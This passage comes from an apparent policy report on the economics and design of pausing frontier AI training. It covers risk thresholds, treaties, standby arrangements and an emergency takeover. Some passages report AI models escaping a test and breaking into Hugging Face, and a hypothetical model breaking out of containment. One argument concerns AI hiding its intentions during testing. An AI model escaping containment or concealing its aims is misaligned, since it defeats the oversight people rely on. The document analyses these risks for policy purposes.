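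Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly toward very capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Gan's model usually favors an earlier pause. The two differ mainly because Bostrom assumes that safety research becomes much more productive once researchers can study the actual system.

The best date also differs between people. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a government that gives their interests extra weight should wait less. A medical breakthrough that didn't depend on superintelligence would justify a longer wait, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely one is.

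### Counting future people

Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today. In a note on the online version, he stresses that an overall judgment would have to consider other factors, including humanity's long-term survival. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, whereas a short delay would only postpone some benefits for people who live later.

Counting even one future generation lowers the reduction in risk needed to justify a halt. When Jones adds a generation as large as today's population, and values a newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the loss from extinction triples, so the break-even reduction for a $1 trillion halt falls from 0.03 to 0.01 percentage points.

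Counting thousands of future generations in the calculation would justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on reasoning that would demand such extreme sacrifices from people today, and that they don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. The break-even figure of 0.03 points supports the second claim, since it doesn't count future people.

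### Faster growth against the risk of extinction

The main cost of a permanent ban would be the growth people gave up. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how large a one-time risk of extinction society should accept if AI would raise consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent a year.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

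In the second case, Jones's assumptions put well-being today at 6 units a year and the ceiling at 7. After discounting, all future well-being adds up to 325 units without AI and 341.7 with it. The gamble is worthwhile if (1 − risk) × 341.7 is more than 325, so society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. If AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the total would be 350 units, and the limit would rise only to 7.1 percent.

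The acceptable risk rises sharply if AI also makes people live longer. When Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate, the total with AI is 458 units and the acceptable risk is 29 percent. In this model, extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, address a similar question and get a much stricter answer. ("P(doom)" is a common name for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) In their baseline, they assume that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year and that the coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5. Under these assumptions, society should accept a risk of immediate extinction of no more than 0.28 percent.

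| Coefficient of risk aversion | Jones, growth only | Jones, growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | Not reported |

Concern for distant generations does not explain the low threshold. In the same baseline, Growiec and Prettner find that society should accept AI that is certain to cause extinction, as long as the extinction happens at least 196 years later. Discounting at 3 percent a year makes events that far away almost irrelevant.

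The threshold depends mainly on how good life is assumed to be already. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, and their thresholds are consistent with a starting point of about 47,000 times subsistence. This would be true if average consumption were about $47,000 a year and people could survive on $1 a year. At that level, people already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible well-being, so even enormous growth adds almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using Jones's value in Growiec and Prettner's equations raises the threshold from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

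The 0.28 percent threshold is therefore a poor guide to policy, though the finding that risk aversion matters a great deal is sound. Growiec and Prettner report that most estimates of the risk-aversion coefficient are above 1, so the 35 and 45 percent limits probably allow too much risk.

Houlden (2024), which extends *The AI Dilemma*, finds that the case for accepting high risks is also weaker when the economy has other sources of growth. In Jones's 4.9 percent case, for example, raising growth without AI from 2 to 3 percent a year lowers the limit to 3.4 percent.

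Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, mainly compares developing AI with never developing it. A temporary pause would give up only a few months or years of faster growth. If the risk is 3 percent and the acceptable limit is 4.9 percent, developing AI is better than banning it forever, but a pause that cut the risk to 2 percent might be better still. Jones says delay could be the best choice while the risk can still fall, but does not model it.

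### Speed, cumulative risk and learning

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster growth might make humanity safer in the long run. In their model, as Growiec and Prettner describe it, the risk of existential catastrophe in any year rises with consumption and falls when society gives up some consumption for safety. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend a larger share of their resources on safety. The risk therefore rises and then falls, and faster growth can get humanity through the most dangerous period sooner.

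The argument for speed depends on whether danger comes from time spent at a certain stage or from each new step. Suppose a stage carries a 0.5 percent risk of extinction every year and lasts 20 years, for a total risk of about 10 percent. Moving through the stage twice as fast cuts that to about 5 percent. But if the 10 percent comes from building a particular series of new systems, building them in half the time does not reduce the risk and leaves less time for precautions. Gan's model includes both kinds of danger. The argument for speed also assumes that society responds to the danger by paying for safety.

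In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the choice to adopt a risky technology in some industries before others, which earlier models omit. The technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and if it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to stop using it. Each industry should therefore wait until the immediate gain from adoption exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology.

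Waiting helps because each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the technology will cause a disaster, and that if it will, the disaster has a 10 percent chance of striking in any given year. After ten years without one, their estimate should fall from 20 percent to about 8 percent. In the model, adoption starts slowly and speeds up as confidence grows.

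A faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable. When growth is very fast, most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports gradual adoption of AI better than it supports a halt to training. They assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many industries use the technology. That assumption is reasonable for an AI system that testers can already study, but a halt to training might leave them nothing new to study. They also assume that the damage falls only on industries that use the technology. This fits disinformation or job losses much better than an AI system that escapes human control, which would harm people who never used it.

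### People who think the risk is close to zero

According to a list that Growiec and Prettner use, the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the probability of an AI catastrophe below 0.01 percent, and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, put it at 0.38 percent. Both estimates are far below the medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

| Probability of catastrophe | Value of removing all the risk | Share of the risk that a $1 trillion halt must remove |
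|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $340 billion | More than all of it |
| 0.38% | $12.9 trillion | 7.7% |
| 5% | $170 trillion | 0.6% |
| 10% | $340 trillion | 0.3% |

If LeCun's estimate of the risk is right, a $1 trillion halt would not be worth its cost even if it removed all of the risk. Under the superforecasters' estimate, which is also low, the same halt could be worth its cost if it removed about a thirteenth of the risk. A low estimate therefore justifies rejecting a halt only if the estimate is extremely low or the halt is unlikely to work.

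LeCun's estimate of the risk doesn't support Growiec and Prettner's claim that, even on that estimate, society should give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid the risk. Their calculation assumes a total risk of about 2 percent once AI has taken control of the world's main decisions, which is about 200 times LeCun's figure. LeCun's figure is so low mainly because, in Growiec and Prettner's illustration of it, AI almost never takes control.

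### Whether such probabilities can support policy

A more basic objection is that nobody should base policy on these numbers, whether high or low. Insurers estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no records of other civilizations that built advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner call the experts' figures "guesstimates" and note that they range from 0 to almost 100 percent. Jones describes the yearly risks in one example as "completely made up". The change in risk from a particular pause is even harder to estimate than the risk itself.

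The low break-even figure makes this problem worse. Almost any frightening story could seem to justify a trillion-dollar cost if it only has to make a 0.03-point reduction in risk plausible. An opponent could just as easily claim that the same measure raises the risk by 0.03 points, and no experiment could show who was right.

One reply is that rejecting a pause also depends on a judgment about risk. A government that lets training continue acts as if a pause would reduce the risk too little to justify the disruption. Officials can make that judgment without an exact probability. Growiec and Prettner, for example, calculate how high the risk would have to be to change the decision, and decline to predict the risk itself.

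That reply justifies thinking about the risk, but it doesn't show that any particular pause would help. Officials should at least be able to explain how a large intervention would reduce the danger and what they would expect to see if it worked. They might check whether a laboratory had fixed known security flaws, or whether its researchers could now detect a fault that testers had planted in a model. These results could show that a pause was achieving nothing, though they would not give a probability of extinction.

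Bostrom studies a version of this approach in which the launch date depends on test results. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine tests in ten, and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight in ten. These two systems are hard to tell apart with such weak tests, but a very dangerous system stands out because it fails repeatedly. Testing still improves the average outcome, either by allowing an earlier launch or by reducing the risk at launch.

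### What economists think about slowing AI

The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of mostly European economists whether slowing the use of AI would be a better way to assess its harms than releasing it and studying the results. Of the 39 who answered, 10 agreed, 11 disagreed and 18 were uncertain. Those who agreed and those who disagreed were about equally confident, with average ratings of 5.2 and 5.6 out of 10.

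The economists' comments were mostly about whether a slowdown was possible, not how much risk would justify one. Olivier Blanchard was unsure what slowing AI would mean in practice or how anyone could enforce it. Lubos Pastor disagreed with slowing AI and wrote that countries that slow down "will soon lag behind". Silvana Tenreyro agreed with slowing it and cited Jones's work on existential risk.

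The survey shows no consensus for or against slowing AI. It is also only indirect evidence about a training halt, because the question was about the use of AI and how to learn about harms in general. An economist could oppose slower adoption and still support a pause in training the most powerful models.

### Which uncertainties change the verdict

The following table starts with a halt that costs $1 trillion and causes 50,000 American deaths by delaying medicine, then changes one assumption at a time.

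| Assumption | Range | Break-even reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | | 0.04 |
| Transition cost | $0.5 trillion to $3 trillion | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Value of a life | $15 million to $5 million | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Share of deaths that AI medicine would have prevented in the lost four months | 1% to 50% | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| Future people | None to one generation | 0.04 to 0.01 |

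Someone who expects a pause to cut the risk by a full point can support it without settling any of these questions, while someone who shares LeCun's view should reject it in every row of the table. Better estimates of the transition cost matter mostly to people who expect a very small reduction in risk. Very little of the $20 trillion fall in share values in McCluskey's forecast is a transition cost, but even counting all of it would raise the break-even reduction in risk only to about 0.6 points.

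The effect of the pause on risk matters much more, because the pause could raise the risk instead of lowering it. The effect depends on whether researchers use the time well, whether rivals also stop, and whether the pause comes at a stage when safety work is productive. Radical life extension could also change the answer. If superintelligence would soon let people live for centuries, each year of delay would have to reduce the risk by roughly half a percentage point to be worthwhile.

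The losses from delay would continue indefinitely under a permanent ban, so disagreements about risk aversion and longer lives could decide whether a ban is worthwhile, even though they hardly affect the decision about a six-month pause.

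## Which designs keep the disruption small?

The terms of a pause or takeover largely determine its cost. A government could switch off every AI chip overnight with no end date, or it could stop only the largest training runs, under rules it had already agreed with companies and other countries. Many terms that save money also weaken the measure, so they are worthwhile only if it still achieves most of the reduction in risk.

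| Design choice | What it saves | What it makes worse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping training only | Idle chips, lost service | Companies can still improve existing models | Good that chips can switch; none on prices if all switch at once |
| Advance notice | Switching and contract costs | A rush to finish | Good for the rush; weak for the savings |
| Exemptions | Useful research | Evasion, inspection costs | Moderate, from biology and railroads |
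| Compensation and support | Skilled staff, hardship | Risky investment beforehand | Good for staff; mostly theory for investment |
| Preparation | Delays, lawsuits, needlessly broad shutdowns | Standing costs if never used | Good from airlines; untested in AI |
| A fixed end date | Uncertainty, departures | Waiting it out | Weak, from a few cases |
| Verified coordination | Leakage | Inspections, slow negotiation | Strong reasoning; no AI example |

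### Stopping training but not inference

If only large training runs stop, customers keep the models they use, and companies can rent out spare computing power. As a stopgap, the AI Futures Project suggests making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Chips without customers would stand idle, but inspectors would have a simple rule to check. A longer-lasting version would reserve at least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for work on stronger models.

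Companies could still find ways to make progress. A developer could have a friendly customer use its model to write training material, then buy the material for its next training run. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. Engineers could also keep making existing models cheaper to run. A broader ban would block more of this progress, but it would put more people out of work and leave more machines idle.

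### Notice and the rush to finish

Advance notice gives customers time to test a substitute and companies time to renegotiate contracts. It also lets developers do more work before the ban starts, as the United States did before the 1958 nuclear test moratorium. Suppose a government announces a six-month halt two months early, and companies rent extra chips to fit two extra months' worth of training into the notice period. The halt then removes only four months of training. Companies could also generate training data in advance and use it as soon as the halt ends.

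A government can reduce this problem by giving notice only to the people who need it. It could ban new large training runs from the day of the announcement, let companies save any partly trained models, and still give customers months of warning before a model is withdrawn. It is uncertain how much the notice would help, since most companies made little use of the two years' notice they had before the GDPR.

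### Exemptions and evasion

Exemptions protect work whose value outweighs the risk it adds. For example, they let about half of the paused American virus projects continue. But if an exemption is easy to claim, everyone will claim it. In 1917, priority tags on rail freight became useless because too many shipments had them.

Safety research is the hardest exemption to police, because a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of exempt work, with limited exceptions. A company that used the exemption to build a stronger model would then pay for the research and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing their company's best methods, since rivals would see them. The group would start by exempting 5 percent of computing power and raise the share to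 about 25 percent only if the rule produced useful safety work.

An exemption for small projects is easier to check and would spare many of the university groups that could lose staff within weeks. Its size limit would have to fall over time, though, because better methods let people train an equally capable model with less computing power.

### Compensation and deterrence

Most compensation is a transfer, so it lowers the cost to society only when it prevents a real loss, such as a research team breaking up. The study of late NIH grants suggests that paying salaries for the first few weeks would help most, since laboratories with a second grant lost nobody. This money can easily fail to reach the people who need it most, as happened with BP's fund for rig workers.

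Paying investors in full could make the next intervention more expensive. Suppose a company is considering a $10 billion data center and sees a 30 percent chance that a ban will make it worthless. Without compensation, its expected loss is $3 billion, so it may build something smaller or easier to reuse. If the government promises full repayment, the company can ignore that risk, and taxpayers bear the loss. A government could limit this by compensating only for investments made before it first proposed the ban. The government would also need a better formula than the railroads' three-year average.

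Researchers may need other work more than they need cash. After the Cold War, the International Science and Technology Center gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful projects, partly to keep them from selling their skills to other weapons programs. A similar program for AI researchers would reduce hardship and make them less likely to take their skills to AI projects that the policy doesn't cover.

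### A data center pause in exchange for a deal

Bernstein and Bloom (2026), in *The Data Center Pause We Need*, propose using a halt in construction to negotiate two kinds of agreements. Developers would sign agreements with construction unions that set wages and training standards and rule out strikes and lockouts. They would also sign agreements with local communities covering cheaper electricity and water, new infrastructure and local hiring, with penalties and an independent monitor. Over time, more of the equipment would come from American factories.

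The labor agreements could save money later, since a stalled project can cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year in financing. Community agreements might also prevent some local bans. But neither kind of agreement replaces the wages electricians lose during the pause, and unions have warned that restrictions endanger thousands of jobs. Letting developers finish half-built sites would avoid much of that loss.

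A pause that ends only when everyone signs would give each party a reason to hold out for more. Domestic manufacturing would be an especially poor condition for ending the pause, because waits for large electrical transformers already reach four years. Bernstein and Bloom accept that the manufacturing part would take much longer than the rest. Their proposal is mainly about sharing the gains from AI. They want comprehensive safety rules as part of a broader deal, but a construction pause by itself would let companies keep training frontier models in their existing data centers.

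### Agreeing terms before an emergency

In a standby arrangement, a government and companies agree in advance on terms that apply only in an emergency. The US Civil Reserve Air Fleet has worked this way since December 1951. The government created the fleet after the Berlin Airlift, when it had used commercial aircraft without a standing plan, according to The War Zone's *What The Civil Reserve Air Fleet Is*.

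Airlines join the Civil Reserve Air Fleet voluntarily, pledging aircraft by contract in return for access to the military's peacetime transport business. To join the international part of the fleet, an airline must commit at least 30 percent of its suitable passenger aircraft and 15 percent of its suitable cargo aircraft, with four crews for each, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. The military can call up the fleet in three stages, from a regional crisis to national mobilization. Airlines then have 24 to 48 hours to get an aircraft ready. They continue to fly and maintain it, while the military decides where it goes.

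Before joining, an airline also knows roughly what a call-up will pay. *Chapter 961* of the U.S. Code requires a "fair and reasonable" rate, and Air Mobility Command, which runs the program, guarantees each activated aircraft at least 12 hours of use a day.

The military first activated the fleet in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and called up 38 aircraft. It activated the second stage in January 1991 without warning. By the end of May, the airlines had flown 5,460 missions and carried 726,000 passengers for $1.4 billion, or about $256,000 a mission, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 17, 1990*. GAO's *Military Airlift* (1996) reports that the airlines supplied 62 percent of the Air Force's passenger capacity and 27 percent of its cargo capacity.

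Keeping the fleet on standby costs less than the total value of the contracts. In the 2007 fiscal year, the military guaranteed airlines $379 million of business and expected to award another $2.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF)*. Most of that money presumably bought flights the military needed anyway, so the extra cost is only what the military pays above the cheapest alternative. GAO's *Military Readiness* found that Boeing 747s flew 94 percent of commercial missions over ten months, and that more than 40 percent of recent missions did not use all their capacity. Smaller aircraft might have cost less and spread the business among more airlines.

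An AI company could similarly agree in advance which chips it would switch to safety research, what it would be paid and which inspectors could enter its data centers. This would avoid the ten months of bargaining that followed the railroad takeover. A first stage might require only more reporting, and the last might stop large training runs.

The incentives would be weaker for AI companies than for airlines. In an emergency, an airline does its normal work for a different customer, whereas an AI company would have to stop some of its most valuable work. Government contracts also matter less to a company with hundreds of millions of users. A voluntary arrangement might attract only companies that would have cooperated anyway, so a law would probably have to require the last stage.

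### The July 2026 request

Staff at the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The signers want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" in the future. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they do not ask any company to slow down now.

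*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the list that day, when it had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The blogger Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signers included Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes an early count of 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, together about 4 percent of the three companies' staff. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

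The request is only for preparation, so it would cause little disruption compared with a halt. It attracted broad support partly because it left out the difficult terms, such as what would trigger a slowdown and how long it would last. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticized it for understating the danger and doubted that security measures and oversight could contain self-improving AI.

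Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare by building an "Off Switch", the legal, technical and institutional ability to halt AI development on demand. They argue that even people who doubt the need for a halt should want that ability. The Institute for Progress proposes 23 preparatory measures, chosen partly because they would hardly slow the spread of existing AI and would be useful even if AI never automated its own research.

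Preparation matters most for an international halt. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could restrict its own companies with little setup. But if several countries stopped without reliable ways to check on one another, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips. Equipment that limits chips to inference could prevent this, but someone has to develop and install it first.

### Coordination and verification

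In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in AI training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. According to Lawfare, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. A pause that binds every competitor and lets each check that the others have stopped would remove much of that problem.

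Companies that make such an agreement among themselves may break antitrust law, a problem that one OpenAI signer of the July statement raised. But in a September letter, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Their support would not protect the companies from federal antitrust law, so a federal rule or exemption would be safer.

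A pause can also be designed to start only when tests find a problem. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause together if a model fails, and resume once it meets agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, from voluntary to legally required. It would avoid disruption while models looked safe, but the pause could start too late if the tests missed a danger. It would also give developers a reason to choose easy tests. A serious incident can sometimes prompt a pause without an agreement, as when OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

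### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for an international halt comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the agreement and would have to agree on major decisions. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Inference on existing models would continue, as would narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

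The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. A facility would have to close if inspectors could not verify how it used its chips. The draft would therefore make less hardware unusable than a ban on all AI chips, but it could still force many owners to move or shut down. Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the models they already use.

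The draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or easier to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After five years, a training run of about 4 × 10²¹ operations could match one that needs 10²⁴ today, and it would be too small to require monitoring. Limiting research slows this decline but harms careers and prevents useful discoveries. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so the direct effect on employment would be small.

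They want worldwide participation because they estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. They acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and might have to last for decades. A shorter pause of perhaps five years might also reduce the risk substantially.

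Countries could adopt the plan in stages. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) begins with the United States and China tracking their own chips and promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then tell each other about major training runs and later negotiate limits. Staging would give inspectors time to learn, but also give companies years of notice in which to rush.

*AI Breakout Time* (2026) draws on a different precedent, the nuclear deal that aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. A similar AI agreement would keep developers a set distance from a dangerous capability. It could freeze every company at its current level or let the slower ones catch up with the leader. Letting them catch up would idle fewer researchers and preserve more competition, but more companies would have the most dangerous models.

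Negotiators may not reach any of these agreements. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* responds to the argument that politicians are more likely to pass a "second best" pause that binds only one country, lacks important export controls and does more harm than good. That outcome is possible, but even a pause in one country could be useful if it ended before rivals caught up.

### How a pause should end

An announced end date lets companies decide whether to keep their staff and leases. It helped Gulf rig companies keep their crews during the 2010 drilling moratorium. But it also lets a company wait out the pause without fixing any safety problems. A pause that ends only when laboratories meet safety conditions gives them a reason to fix those problems, but they can't plan for it because they don't know when it will end, and someone has to judge whether they have met the conditions.

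Few proposals settle what those conditions should be. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats the question as unresolved and surveys earlier treaties for guidance. Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but an article from the National University of Singapore criticizes the company for not answering any of these questions. Scher and colleagues suggest that AI safety researchers should first have a record of solving safety problems over several years, that experts should agree the methods work, and that strong controls on misuse should be in place. Meeting these conditions might take decades.

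The two approaches can be combined through a sunset clause, which ends the pause on a set date unless legislators renew it. If the law also lists the tests that would justify renewal, a company cannot simply wait for the date, and officials have to explain why the pause should continue. MIRI's draft would make the restrictions harder to end. It provides for a review every three years and would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that year, the other members could make sure the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

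### Could a temporary pause become indefinite?

The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a temporary AI pause could turn into an indefinite one. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no predictable end. Governments might ban advanced AI openly, keep extending a temporary measure, or set rules too strict for anyone to meet.

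His main reason is that safety may be impossible to prove. If people fear that an AI system is hiding its intentions, good behavior in tests will not fully reassure them. A long pause would also build up a compute overhang, so lifting it would look more dangerous each year. Other groups, such as workers worried about their jobs, might also want to keep the pause. Germany suspended some of its reactors for three months in 2011 and then closed them permanently.

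Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would be very harmful. As computers and training methods improved, more people could afford to build advanced AI, and stopping them all might eventually require a worldwide police state. He estimates that even if governments made computer hardware about ten times as expensive, normal progress could cancel the increase within a decade.

Critics reply that the same difficulty makes an indefinite pause unlikely. Once other countries started to catch up, governments would face strong pressure to lift the pause, and most people would prefer lifting it to living under constant surveillance. Controls on the few factories that make advanced chips might also work for a long time without intruding on ordinary life. Regulators could allow particular kinds of AI as they became confident in each one, instead of waiting for proof that all AI is safe. If the danger remained,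 extending the pause might be right.

The historical cases are inconclusive. Barnett notes that the pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research ended, while bans on human cloning have lasted. Germany had already planned to give up nuclear power before 2011. AI companies are also richer and more influential than they were when he wrote, which makes a pause less likely to be forgotten and become permanent. But his argument about proof is strong, and it counts against any pause that ends only when developers prove their systems safe.

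Even a small chance of an indefinite pause can account for most of the expected cost. Suppose a six-month halt costs $1 trillion, but there is a 10 percent chance that it lasts ten years and costs $30 trillion. The expected cost is then $3.9 trillion, and the reduction in risk needed to break even rises from about 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points. This comparison leaves out the additional danger a longer pause might prevent, but it shows why a sunset clause can be worth more than any saving during the first six months.

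### A six-month training halt

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI companies' training chips do work worth $10 billion a month, and their inference chips do work worth another $10 billion. When training stops, the training chips can do other work worth $5 billion a month.

In the less disruptive version, Congress has already passed the law and trained the inspectors. New large training runs stop on the day of the announcement, inference continues, and researchers can use spare chips for published safety work. The law covers every American developer and ends after six months unless Congress renews it. In the more disruptive version, the order comes as a surprise. For two months inspectors cannot tell training from inference, so every chip stays off. After the halt ends, developers wait four more months for permission to train, much as drillers waited for permits in the Gulf.

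| Loss | Cheaper version | Dearer version |
|---|---|---|
| All chips switched off | None | $40 billion |
| Training chips doing less valuable work during the halt | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| The same loss while waiting for approval | None | $20 billion |
| Inspections, lost staff and restarting | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| Total | $33 billion | $85 billion |

The more expensive version costs more than two and a half times as much as the cheaper one, even before counting what customers lose beyond the price of the service. But it delays training by four more months, which might gain more time for safety research. Congress needs time to prepare the cheaper version, and if that takes two years, the halt will begin with much more capable models already in use.

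### An emergency takeover of one company

Suppose the government takes control of the fictional company Halden AI because Halden cannot contain a model that has broken out of a test.

| Decision | Cheaper version | Dearer version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A standby law passed by Congress | A presidential order without clear authority |
| What the government controls | Training and security | The whole company |
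| Staff | Keep their jobs and shares; key people already have clearances | Anyone without a clearance must stop work |
| Customers | Keep access to unaffected models | Lose access, starting with foreigners |
| Payment | A fair rent, by a method agreed in advance | A formula based on past profits, disputed in court |
| End | After 90 days unless Congress extends it | No date |

In the more disruptive version, researchers may leave and customers may cancel contracts before anyone knows who will own Halden. If a court then returns the company after eight weeks, as happened with the steel mills in 1952, Halden has to go through a second change of control without the people who left, and the original danger may remain.

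The less disruptive takeover relies on Halden's own managers, who may have caused the emergency or may hide how serious it is. The standby law would therefore need to let officials replace the people in charge of security and disconnect the model without the company's consent. Halden would have to give a few outside engineers enough access before any emergency to be ready to do this, which would be a lasting burden and a security risk.
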